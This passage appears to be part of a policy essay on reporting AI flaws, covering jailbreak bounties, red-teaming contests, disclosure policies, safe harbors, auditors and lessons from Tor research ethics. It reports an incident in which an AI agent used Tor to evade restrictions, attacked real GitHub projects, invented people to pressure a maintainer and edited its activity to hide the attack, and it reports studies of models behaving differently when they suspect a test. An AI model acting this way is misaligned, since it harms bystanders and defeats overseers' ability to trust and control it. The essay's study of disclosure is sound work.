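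Anthropic has been more open about results. It published the number of testers, their scores, the payments and its own mistakes, though it withheld some details of its defenses. But Anthropic chose what to publish about its own product, and its footnote about the experts who beat the two-stage version omits how many there were and how long they took.

Testers who refuse these terms give up the reward and the permission to test, and they may have to rely on a safe harbor that does not clearly cover them. A company that wanted to keep weaknesses quiet could get much the same effect from a bounty as from a threat to sue, and the finder would prefer the bounty. A narrower agreement that kept prompts and dangerous answers confidential but let testers publish their success rates after a fixed delay would protect the public almost as well.

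### Reports written by AI

People now use language models to write bug reports in bulk for ordinary software bounties, and many of the reports describe bugs that do not exist. Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 after a flood of such reports.

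A report takes seconds to generate and much longer to check. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 20 of them real, and spends half an hour checking each one. It needs 500 hours to find 20 bugs, or 25 hours per bug. If it runs a private program instead and receives only 100 reports, all from people with a good record, and these include 15 of the real bugs, it spends a little over three hours per bug. But it misses the other five bugs, and newcomers find it harder to build a record.

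Tor's developers learned in 2026 that many AI-found bugs are real, so ignoring them all would be a mistake. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling the expected increase, in which the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first.

Jailbreak contests with fixed questions are easier to protect from bad reports, because the organizer can run the submitted prompt and have another model grade the answers. In Anthropic's public challenge, the grader refused to score about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. A person still has to read open-ended complaints, such as a claim that a model gives biased career advice. Testers can also learn to tailor their submissions to an automatic grader, as some did in Anthropic's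 first bounty.

Contests have the opposite problem, a shortage of good testers. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site, the Arena, with $300,000 in prizes for hiding instructions where agents will read them. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and new scenarios appeared every week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, the company's head, told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that fewer people were now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up.

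If strong testers leave, a model will appear to get safer even if it has not changed. Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises and training certificates, and invites its best performers to paid work. It also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards. In the public Arena, a human participant has to direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

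## 2025 and 2026: rules for reporting AI flaws and protecting those who report them

Bounties cover only the flaws a company has decided to pay for. Someone who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese may have no program to enter and no obvious person to tell. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people in this position usually email a single company, post the flaw on social media before somebody else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it.

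Ordinary security bugs in the same products were much easier to report. People who found them had legal promises, reporting platforms and rewards, and Google alone had paid $12 million in rewards the year before. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who had led the 2024 safe harbor proposal, thought the companies' own testers were very good but could not cover everything. About a billion people were using AI models in dozens of languages, and a testing team probably has no fluent speakers of some of them.

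### A standard form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard flaw report with rules for researchers, disclosure programs with legal protection, and a center to pass reports between companies. The paper has 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and several universities. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT researchers had exposed Tor users in 2014, also took part. So did HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which stood to gain because their business is running reporting programs.

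Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarizes what goes into a flaw report. The example below fills in the main fields for an invented case.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Name and version of the chatbot, used through its phone app |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:10 to 16:40 |
| Description | Recommends twice the safe dose of a common painkiller when asked in Portuguese |
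| How to reproduce it | The questions, the settings and any earlier messages |
| Policy violated | The company's own rule against dangerous medical advice |
| Frequency | 12 bad answers to 200 relevant questions |
| Tags | Health, physical harm, may affect other models |

How often a flaw appears matters more for AI models than for most software bugs, because models vary their answers. In the example, the measured rate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. Suppose the company changes the model, asks 20 of the questions again and gets no bad answers. If the change had done nothing, this would still happen 29% of the time (0.94²⁰). The company needs about 50 good answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The tester should also explain how they chose the 200 questions, since picking those most likely to get bad answers will produce a higher rate than ordinary users see.

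Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) also proposes that researchers follow rules of engagement, such as avoiding harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. In return, a company would promise not to sue unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken its rules. This would shift the burden of proof to the company, whereas in 2024 Meta and Anthropic had reserved sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and his colleagues again asked for protection from account bans.

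They wanted the programs to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and to replace the bare email address that many companies offered. With a proper reporting system, someone could submit a flaw anonymously and still answer questions while the company tried to reproduce it. But the company could probably find the account they used by searching its logs for the time and exact questions in the report, so people who most fear a ban would still need a promise that the company won't ban them.

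In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets backed the proposals on HackerOne's behalf and offered Anthropic's bounty, which HackerOne had supported, as a model. That program paid invited testers for universal jailbreaks, so it was much narrower than one that accepts reports of any flaw from anyone.

### A center for shared flaws

The third proposal from Longpre and his colleagues is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone who could help. CERT was founded to do the same job for ordinary software. The center would address a problem the 2024 paper had left open, which is that a jailbreak may work on models from five companies and the finder may know someone at only one of them.

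A report of an AI flaw may need to reach many recipients. Longpre gave the example of a data poisoning attack, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. The data's suppliers need to know about it, and so may companies like Cursor and Perplexity, which build products on other companies' models. The center would also set the publication date and consider requests to postpone it.

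That date would be hard to choose. Suppose five developers each independently have an 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 60 days. The chance that all five do so is 33% (0.8⁵). The center would often have to publish while some products were still vulnerable, or wait for the slowest company and leave the users of every product uninformed. If the flaw affects an open-weight model, copies people have already downloaded may never get a fix.

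Every extra recipient could also leak the attack. If 20 organizations receive a working jailbreak and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The center could reduce this risk by sending the full method only to those who can act on it and a general warning to everyone else. It would still hold a collection of working attacks on many companies' models, which criminals and intelligence agencies would want to steal.

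In April 2025, the researchers were building a prototype website for reports and talking to possible partners about a pilot of the center. Sixteen months later, an evaluation group published a detailed policy on reporting flaws. The policy didn't mention such a center, and under it the group's staff would contact the affected companies themselves.

### One evaluator's policy

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. The policy is dated 27 August 2026.

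A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and it has a specific, feasible technical fix. Break-ins and data leaks usually qualify. Transluce also includes "the small minority of safeguard weaknesses" that are most severe, such as universal jailbreaks and failures that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

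The third condition fits jailbreaks badly. The policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example, but a strict reading of the condition would exclude attacks like the strings that Zou's group published in 2023, which had no general fix. Transluce seems to care more about how dangerous a flaw is than about whether anyone can fix it. That is sensible, but the wording should make this priority clear.

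Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the product is already public, Transluce will generally publish the vulnerability within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. That is a month less than the 90 days that Nasr's group gave OpenAI in 2023. If Transluce reasonably believes that a vulnerability affects other systems, it may warn their developers too, but doesn't promise to.

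Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing a behavioral flaw, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech or a bad response to someone in a mental health crisis. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public. In the painkiller example, there is a good argument for publishing at once, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning about the flaw, while a user who reads about it can stop asking that chatbot about doses. The developer could reasonably reply that a day's notice would have let it add a warning, and Transluce's policy allows for such notice.

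Case-by-case decisions also give an evaluator a lot of power over companies. If Transluce warned one developer about a mental health flaw but published a similar flaw in a competitor's model without notice, the competitor would have reason to complain. An evaluator could reduce suspicion of favoritism by explaining in each report why it did or didn't give notice.

### When the policy does not apply

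Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This matters most for open-weight models. Transluce can give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

Transluce may also withhold some of its test inputs from everyone, including the developer. Suppose it finds 100 inputs that trigger the same flaw and gives the developer 70. After the developer's fix, the model handles 68 of those correctly but only 6 of the 30 that Transluce withheld. The developer has probably trained the model on those 70 without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce could not have detected this if it had shared all 100.

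Under another exception, Transluce may skip advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies that want advance notice a reason to protect researchers. But if Transluce publishes a dangerous jailbreak without notice, the public bears some of the risk, even though it had no say in whether the company offered a safe harbor. The exception for dangerous information should prevent the worst cases.

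The widest exception is for contracts. An evaluator may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to a company's unreleased models or internal documents. Transluce says such an agreement may prevent it from following its own policy, and it promises only to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such an agreement can limit what an evaluator publishes. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that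 there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers could not properly check its judgment. An evaluator who finds a flaw under similar terms could face the same restrictions, though METR's report was not about one.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of the AEF-1 standard. Under that requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. METR's staff also contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

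AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. It deals mainly with independence, access and transparency. For example, the company under evaluation must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. A published disclosure policy supports this independence, because an evaluator that has committed to a rule in advance is harder to persuade to withhold embarrassing findings. Readers can also compare what the evaluator did with what it promised.

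*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all evaluators, as early adoption of AEF-1. The requirement for a disclosure policy likewise applies to evaluators, so it doesn't oblige an AI company to answer a report or fix anything.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have obvious gaps. The checklist covers whether the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or hope to be hired. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still accurately answered no to this question. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the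 checklist required. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also pointed to Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its assessors in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the assessment because of it. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

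These gaps matter for flaw reports because an evaluator can choose what to report and when. An evaluator who hopes for a job, or even another invitation, has a reason to call a flaw minor or agree to a longer delay. Asking about the past few years and pending job offers would add a few lines to a 19-page document.

### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Most people who find flaws have no contract with the company and belong to no evaluation group. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Breaking into an account to prove that its security is weak is clearly security research, but it is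 less clear whether getting a chatbot to encourage an eating disorder counts.

After asking the department for guidance on AI, HackerOne wrote its own promise for companies to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it announced in January (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, and make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The company also agrees to offer support if someone else makes a legal claim against the researcher. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

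HackerOne's instructions for customers address two common complaints. A company can't withdraw the protection from research it already covers, and it can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to look to common best practices. This is better than leaving the decision to the company's "sole discretion", but nobody is assigned to decide the dispute, and a researcher who lost an argument over best practices would still have to go to court.

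The promise is also limited. Adopting it does not change which products or problems a company's reporting program covers, so a company could display the safe harbor badge while its program accepts only ordinary security bugs. HackerOne's description also does not mention account bans, the penalty that AI researchers have most often reported. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, which at least stops a company from quietly dropping it after an embarrassing report.

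HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new safe harbor, so researchers have to check a company's program page for the safe harbor badge before they start.

Some companies have their own terms. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some safety research in 2024, and it also runs a network of vetted red-teamers whom it commissions for particular jobs, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it, researchers must test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do no more than is needed to prove that it exists. They must not reveal even the vulnerability's existence without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. But a researcher who followed Transluce's 60-day rule when Anthropic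 wanted more time could lose the policy's protection. (Anthropic has since closed its unpaid reporting program.)

### Europe

The European Union has gone further, though only for a small group. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that year, and Meta refused. In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing confidential data and following the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

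A promise against technical retaliation should cover account bans, which makes it stronger than HackerOne's. But it protects evaluators whom a company has accepted for access to its most powerful models, and the company sets the criteria for applying. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office asked experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. It has since published a report on the resulting workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict requirements would make audits more credible but might exclude people like Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned.

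The code gives everyone else indirect help at most. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep detailed documentation on their models and provide it on request to the AI Office and to companies that build on the models. The code encourages signatories to publish this documentation but does not require it.

A newer European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, may reach more companies. It requires organizations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear policy on reporting vulnerabilities, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. The standard is not a law, though regulators and large customers may come to expect compliance. A published policy would help people who now keep quiet because they don't know where to send a report, but it doesn't by itself protect them.

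### US state laws and copyright

US states have mostly written AI rules for companies, not researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, and some also require audits. None creates an offense for researchers or a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a powerful AI model.

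Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for hackers, was concerned with people who use a model as a tool, not those who attack the model. A hospital might hire someone to look for weaknesses in its network, and that person might ask a model to help interpret a scan. The model's developer has a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and can't see the hospital's permission, so it has one more reason to refuse. Disclose.io calls this effect an inference and notes that companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. The laws cover only disasters with dozens of victims or more than $1 billion in damage, far beyond any ordinary security test, but Disclose.io worries that companies will block anything resembling the first step toward such a disaster.

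Connecticut's law handles this best. It defines a cyberattack as access without permission, so the hospital's test is not one. But the definition doesn't cover how companies treat researchers, so a company can still refuse to help with the test or close the tester's account. These laws appear to change little for people who attack the models themselves, whose treatment still depends on each company's own terms.

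Copyright law is no closer to protecting good-faith AI research. In 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against exempting such research from section 1201. HackerOne supports an exemption, and supporters can ask again in the current round, but any new exemption is unlikely before 2027.

### Outside auditors

Governments have recently paid more attention to auditors than to independent researchers. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors' main job therefore seems to be checking whether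 a company's safety procedures are adequate and whether its staff follow them, although the first auditors will start work before those standards are due.

Neither commitment gives new permission to researchers without a contract, and the company still chooses who examines it. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists complained that safety claims rested entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they had picked. It proposed a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Hiring auditors voluntarily doesn't resolve that complaint. California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but these would resolve it only if someone other than the company chose or paid the auditor.

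The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists conditions for trusting evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and funding that does not depend on flattering results. They also want redactions to be temporary and limited to protecting interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report might fall within those limits on subject matter, since they concerned competitors, but METR did not state in its summary whether they will expire.

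The letter also says that such evaluators should supplement access for independent researchers, not replace it. These auditors can read internal records and ask engineers why they ignored a warning, but thousands of doctors, lawyers and speakers of less common languages can notice errors that no auditor would think to test for. Auditors could help these outsiders by checking how a company handles their reports, for example by tracing what happened to 50 reports from the past year.

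### What companies do with reports

There is little evidence on how AI companies handle reports of flaws. Stanford HAI wrote in 2025 that people who emailed a developer never heard what became of their report, and Longpre thought that shaming the company on social media did not ensure a fix either. Bug hunters have similar complaints about ordinary software, including slow replies, arguments about severity and little feedback. Neither Stanford HAI nor Longpre gave figures for how often AI companies fail to answer.

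Carlini's group got a better response in 2024, when OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. But a company may treat prominent researchers better than it treats a nurse who reports that a model gave bad advice about painkillers.

A company could show how it handles flaw reports by publishing how many it received in a year, how many it answered within 30 days, how many it accepted as flaws and how many of those flaws it fixed. Counting the fixes would require retesting, which the standard report makes possible. The proposed coordination center would do some of this for the whole industry, since Longpre and his colleagues meant it to track developers' efforts as well as pass on reports.

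Until then, a company that ignores a security report from Transluce can expect Transluce to publish the flaw in about 60 days. A student with an ordinary account can set the same deadline but may lose the account.

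## Which of Tor's arrangements would work for deployed AI models

Proposals for reporting AI flaws mostly borrow from ordinary software security. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want AI companies to adopt the kind of coordination that CERT has provided for software makers since 1988. Both have a stake in the question, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison with Tor, so the judgments here are original analysis.

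Tor is a useful comparison because outsiders often have to test it while other people are using it, a difficulty that most software makers don't face. But each of its arrangements depends on some fact about Tor, such as its code being public, and copying the arrangement may do little for an AI company if that fact isn't true of AI models.

### Who a test can hurt

CERT's 2014 experiment exposed Tor users while it was running, whereas a jailbreak tried from a personal account becomes dangerous only if the answer or the method spreads. Most jailbreak research therefore already follows Tor's advice to attack only your own traffic. Tor's advice on data is more useful to these researchers. A tester who wants to know how often a jailbreak works needs only a count and doesn't have to keep any weapons instructions the model produces. Jansen's group counted visits to an onion site and deleted the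 details. A jailbreak tester could likewise have a program grade each answer, record the result and delete the text.

When Tor researchers keep no data, nobody can check their work later. An AI company usually has its own record of the requests and answers, so it can check the tester's count even after the tester has deleted everything, though other researchers would still have to trust the company's report.

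### An agent that attacked strangers

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor. An AI agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this happened.

AISI set a hacking exercise in which agents looked for a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' hacking filters and connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and have the same resources as a capable human attacker. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

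In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that some attempts had come close to succeeding.

Nobody at AISI had planned to involve GitHub's users. Tor wrote its guidelines on the assumption that researchers decide whether to involve strangers, so a reviewer can read the plan and object. With an agent, the reviewer also has to consider everything the agent could reach, even if the plan doesn't mention it. Tor's preference for a test network therefore applies at least as strongly to agents as to relays.

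A Tor reviewer would have asked AISI why it couldn't use a test network. If the agents only needed tools, AISI could have stored copies locally or allowed access to a short list of sites. Realism was a better reason for internet access, but AISI could have let agents read public websites without letting them post. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

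A small trial might also have revealed the problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If each run independently had about a 21% chance of this, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one case (1 − (34/43)¹⁰). But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the true chance for the first ten runs may have been lower.

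AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, but an instruction might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools, starting just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the agent's notes in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Because the replays started so late in the attack, these figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary run would go wrong. They support AISI's (2026) conclusion that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

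### Copies to practice on

Anyone can download Tor's code and start a private network on a laptop. But only the developer of a closed model can copy it, and handing out copies would make the model open-weight.

Researchers can practice on an open-weight model instead, as Zou's group did in 2023. But that group's attacks worked far better on some commercial models than on others, so researchers still need to test a jailbreak on the deployed model even if it works on the open-weight one.

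A company could also host a test copy with the same filters as its product, where registered testers could work without risking their accounts. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers need a model that doesn't change in the middle of a study. Researchers also need to know whether a filter or the model itself stopped a request, which outsiders often can't tell. The company could keep the test copy unchanged during a study and report what stopped each request. Anthropic did part of this in 2025, when it left its classifiers unchanged for the week of its public challenge.

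The drawback is that the company would see every attempt and might fix a weakness before the tester had finished measuring it. That would help customers but frustrate a tester who hoped to publish. The company's records of the attempts would at least prove who found the weakness first.

The most important thing to copy when testing an agent is its surroundings, and outsiders can build those themselves. Gray Swan's contest, for instance, used simulated tools and patient records. But an AI model may detect that its surroundings are simulated and behave differently, whereas Tor's software runs in much the same way on a real or simulated network.

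Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in a test of their behavior, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test.

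OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated. It might have acted differently on a real network, so good behavior in a simulation is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An attack deserves attention even when the model treats the network as simulated, because a model can also mistake a real network for a simulation.

Testers also have to check that the copy is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It later scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. Checking the network connection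 before each run would have been much easier than searching transcripts afterward.

### Four questions before a jailbreak study

The Tor Research Safety Board's four questions need only modest changes for a jailbreak study.

1. What could the result change? Evidence that a well-protected model will help with biological weapons might delay its release. Another demonstration that a poorly protected model can be rude probably won't change anything.
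2. Which models, accounts, subjects and tools will the study involve, and when will it stop? A tester who wants to ask about weapons has to explain why milder questions won't do. Sometimes they won't, because companies often reserve their strictest filters for the most dangerous subjects. For an agent, the tester should list everything it can reach, including things it isn't supposed to use.
3. What could the study produce that would help an abuser or hurt a bystander? The dangers include the model's answers, the method itself, other products on which the method works, and private data that an agent might find.
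4. Why is the study worth the remaining risk, and what will the researcher publish if a developer never fixes the flaw? Tor's Board asks only the first half of this question, but jailbreak researchers have to plan for flaws that stay open.

AISI would have had trouble answering the second and third questions, because it had not anticipated that agents would use the internet to approach real people.

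A board that reviewed the answers would need people who have broken models, and biologists, chemists and security specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. It would also need a privacy lawyer and someone with experience of coordinating disclosures. Company staff could advise the board on technical matters, such as whether an upcoming change would make a study pointless, but they should not decide on studies of their employer's models or its competitors'. Tor allows only a small minority of its directory authority operators to work for the Tor Project, and an AI board could set a similar limit on company staff.

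The board could not review everything. If it received 1,000 plans a year and three reviewers each spent two hours on every plan, the reviews would take 6,000 hours, or more than three full-time staff. It should therefore concentrate on studies that test agents with access to live systems, cover the most dangerous subjects or involve other people's data. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident while using a chatbot has no plan to review and needs advice on disclosure.

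The board should also review tests that companies and governments run or commission. The Tor Research Safety Board says Tor will put its own design decisions and data collection through the same assessment it offers outsiders. AISI had permission for its July test, and an evaluation partner had built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Authorized testers can do more damage than outsiders because they often work with the safeguards off.

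Tor researchers have a practical reason to seek advice, because the directory authorities are then more likely to leave their relays alone. AI companies could offer something similar by promising not to suspend accounts that researchers use for a reviewed study. Even without that promise, a written review would help a researcher show good faith in a dispute under HackerOne's safe harbor, which refers the two sides to common best practices.

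### A fix that covers only one product

Tor's developers keep a serious bug private until they release a fix but discuss known design weaknesses in public. Jailbreaks have features of both kinds of flaw. Models' general susceptibility to jailbreaks is a design weakness. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant, so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find. Discussing this general susceptibility in public gives abusers nothing they can use.

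A particular jailbreak is more like a bug. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that, given a few examples, some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks. If they are right, reporting a jailbreak privately to the company can protect its customers.

Tor's last step, publishing the details once the fix is out, works less well for AI models. A new release of Tor fixes the bug for everyone who installs it, and the directory authorities can remove relays that still run the old version. But one AI company's new filter doesn't protect a competitor's customers, and no authority can remove old copies of an open-weight model from people's computers.

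Some reports may never reach anyone who can act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automatic reply. Tor's policy sets no deadline for answering reports, but AI companies need a deadline more urgently than Tor does, because anyone with an account can use a working jailbreak the same day.

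Developers and finders also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak that helped with hacking. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. Amazon had found the jailbreak, which reportedly got the model to write demonstrations of how to exploit software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed for defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation.

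If AI had had a severity scale like Tor's, the government and Moussouris would have been arguing about whether the flaw was medium or critical, with written examples to compare it with. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with four measures (Quartz, 2026): how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would also encourage reporting, because a company that fears losing its product for weeks over any jailbreak has little reason to look for one.

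In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, an early version of a shared reporting system that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's coordination process. Tor's experience is a reason for some caution, because CERT researchers attacked Tor's users in 2014. A coordinator that holds other people's jailbreaks should keep them away from its own attack research and publish rules on when the police can have them.

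### Papers, prizes and silence

Outside researchers study Tor mainly for the publications, and publications also motivate AI researchers at universities, such as Zou's group. AI companies can add far larger prizes than Tor can afford. These prizes attract people who have no use for an academic paper, such as the lawyer who became Gray Swan's top performer.

The largest prizes come with confidentiality agreements, so researchers may have to choose between the money and publishing what they find. Anthropic pays a bounty for jailbreaks in biology and other weapons subjects, but participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Its program for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 does not pay, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, warn other affected companies and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

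Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to government pressure over Fable 5 rather than to the severity of the risks. Severity may still explain part of it. Software makers can fix a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, while instructions for a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades. That is a reason to keep the instructions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that the safeguards failed.

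Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They also propose a clearinghouse that would help people who find weaknesses publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by the companies. Finders would then get public credit, which is the main thing Tor offers its researchers, and better pay than Tor provides. In the meantime, companies could at least list finders in their release notes, under a pseudonym if they prefer, as Tor does.

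### Taking away relays and taking away accounts

In 2014, Tor stopped CERT's relays from carrying out the attack by removing them from the network. Banning the person who found a jailbreak, however, leaves the jailbreak working, and anyone who knows it can use it from another account.

Bans are more useful while an attacker is still searching. In one of Anthropic's bounties, testers needed about 53,000 requests for each serious attack they found. A company that closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests can make such a search very slow. But researchers also look most like abusers while they are searching. The advance registration that Longpre and colleagues proposed would help here, particularly if it covered only certain subjects for a limited time.

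A ban by an AI company can also hinder a researcher more than the removal of relays does. A researcher whose relays Tor has removed can still use Tor and test attacks on a private network, but one banned by an AI company loses access to the only copy of the model. Several directory authorities must agree to remove a relay, and anyone can see that it has disappeared from the public list. An AI company decides alone and in private, which strengthens the case for an independent appeal. None of this affects people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because they have no account to close.

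### One jailbreak and four developers

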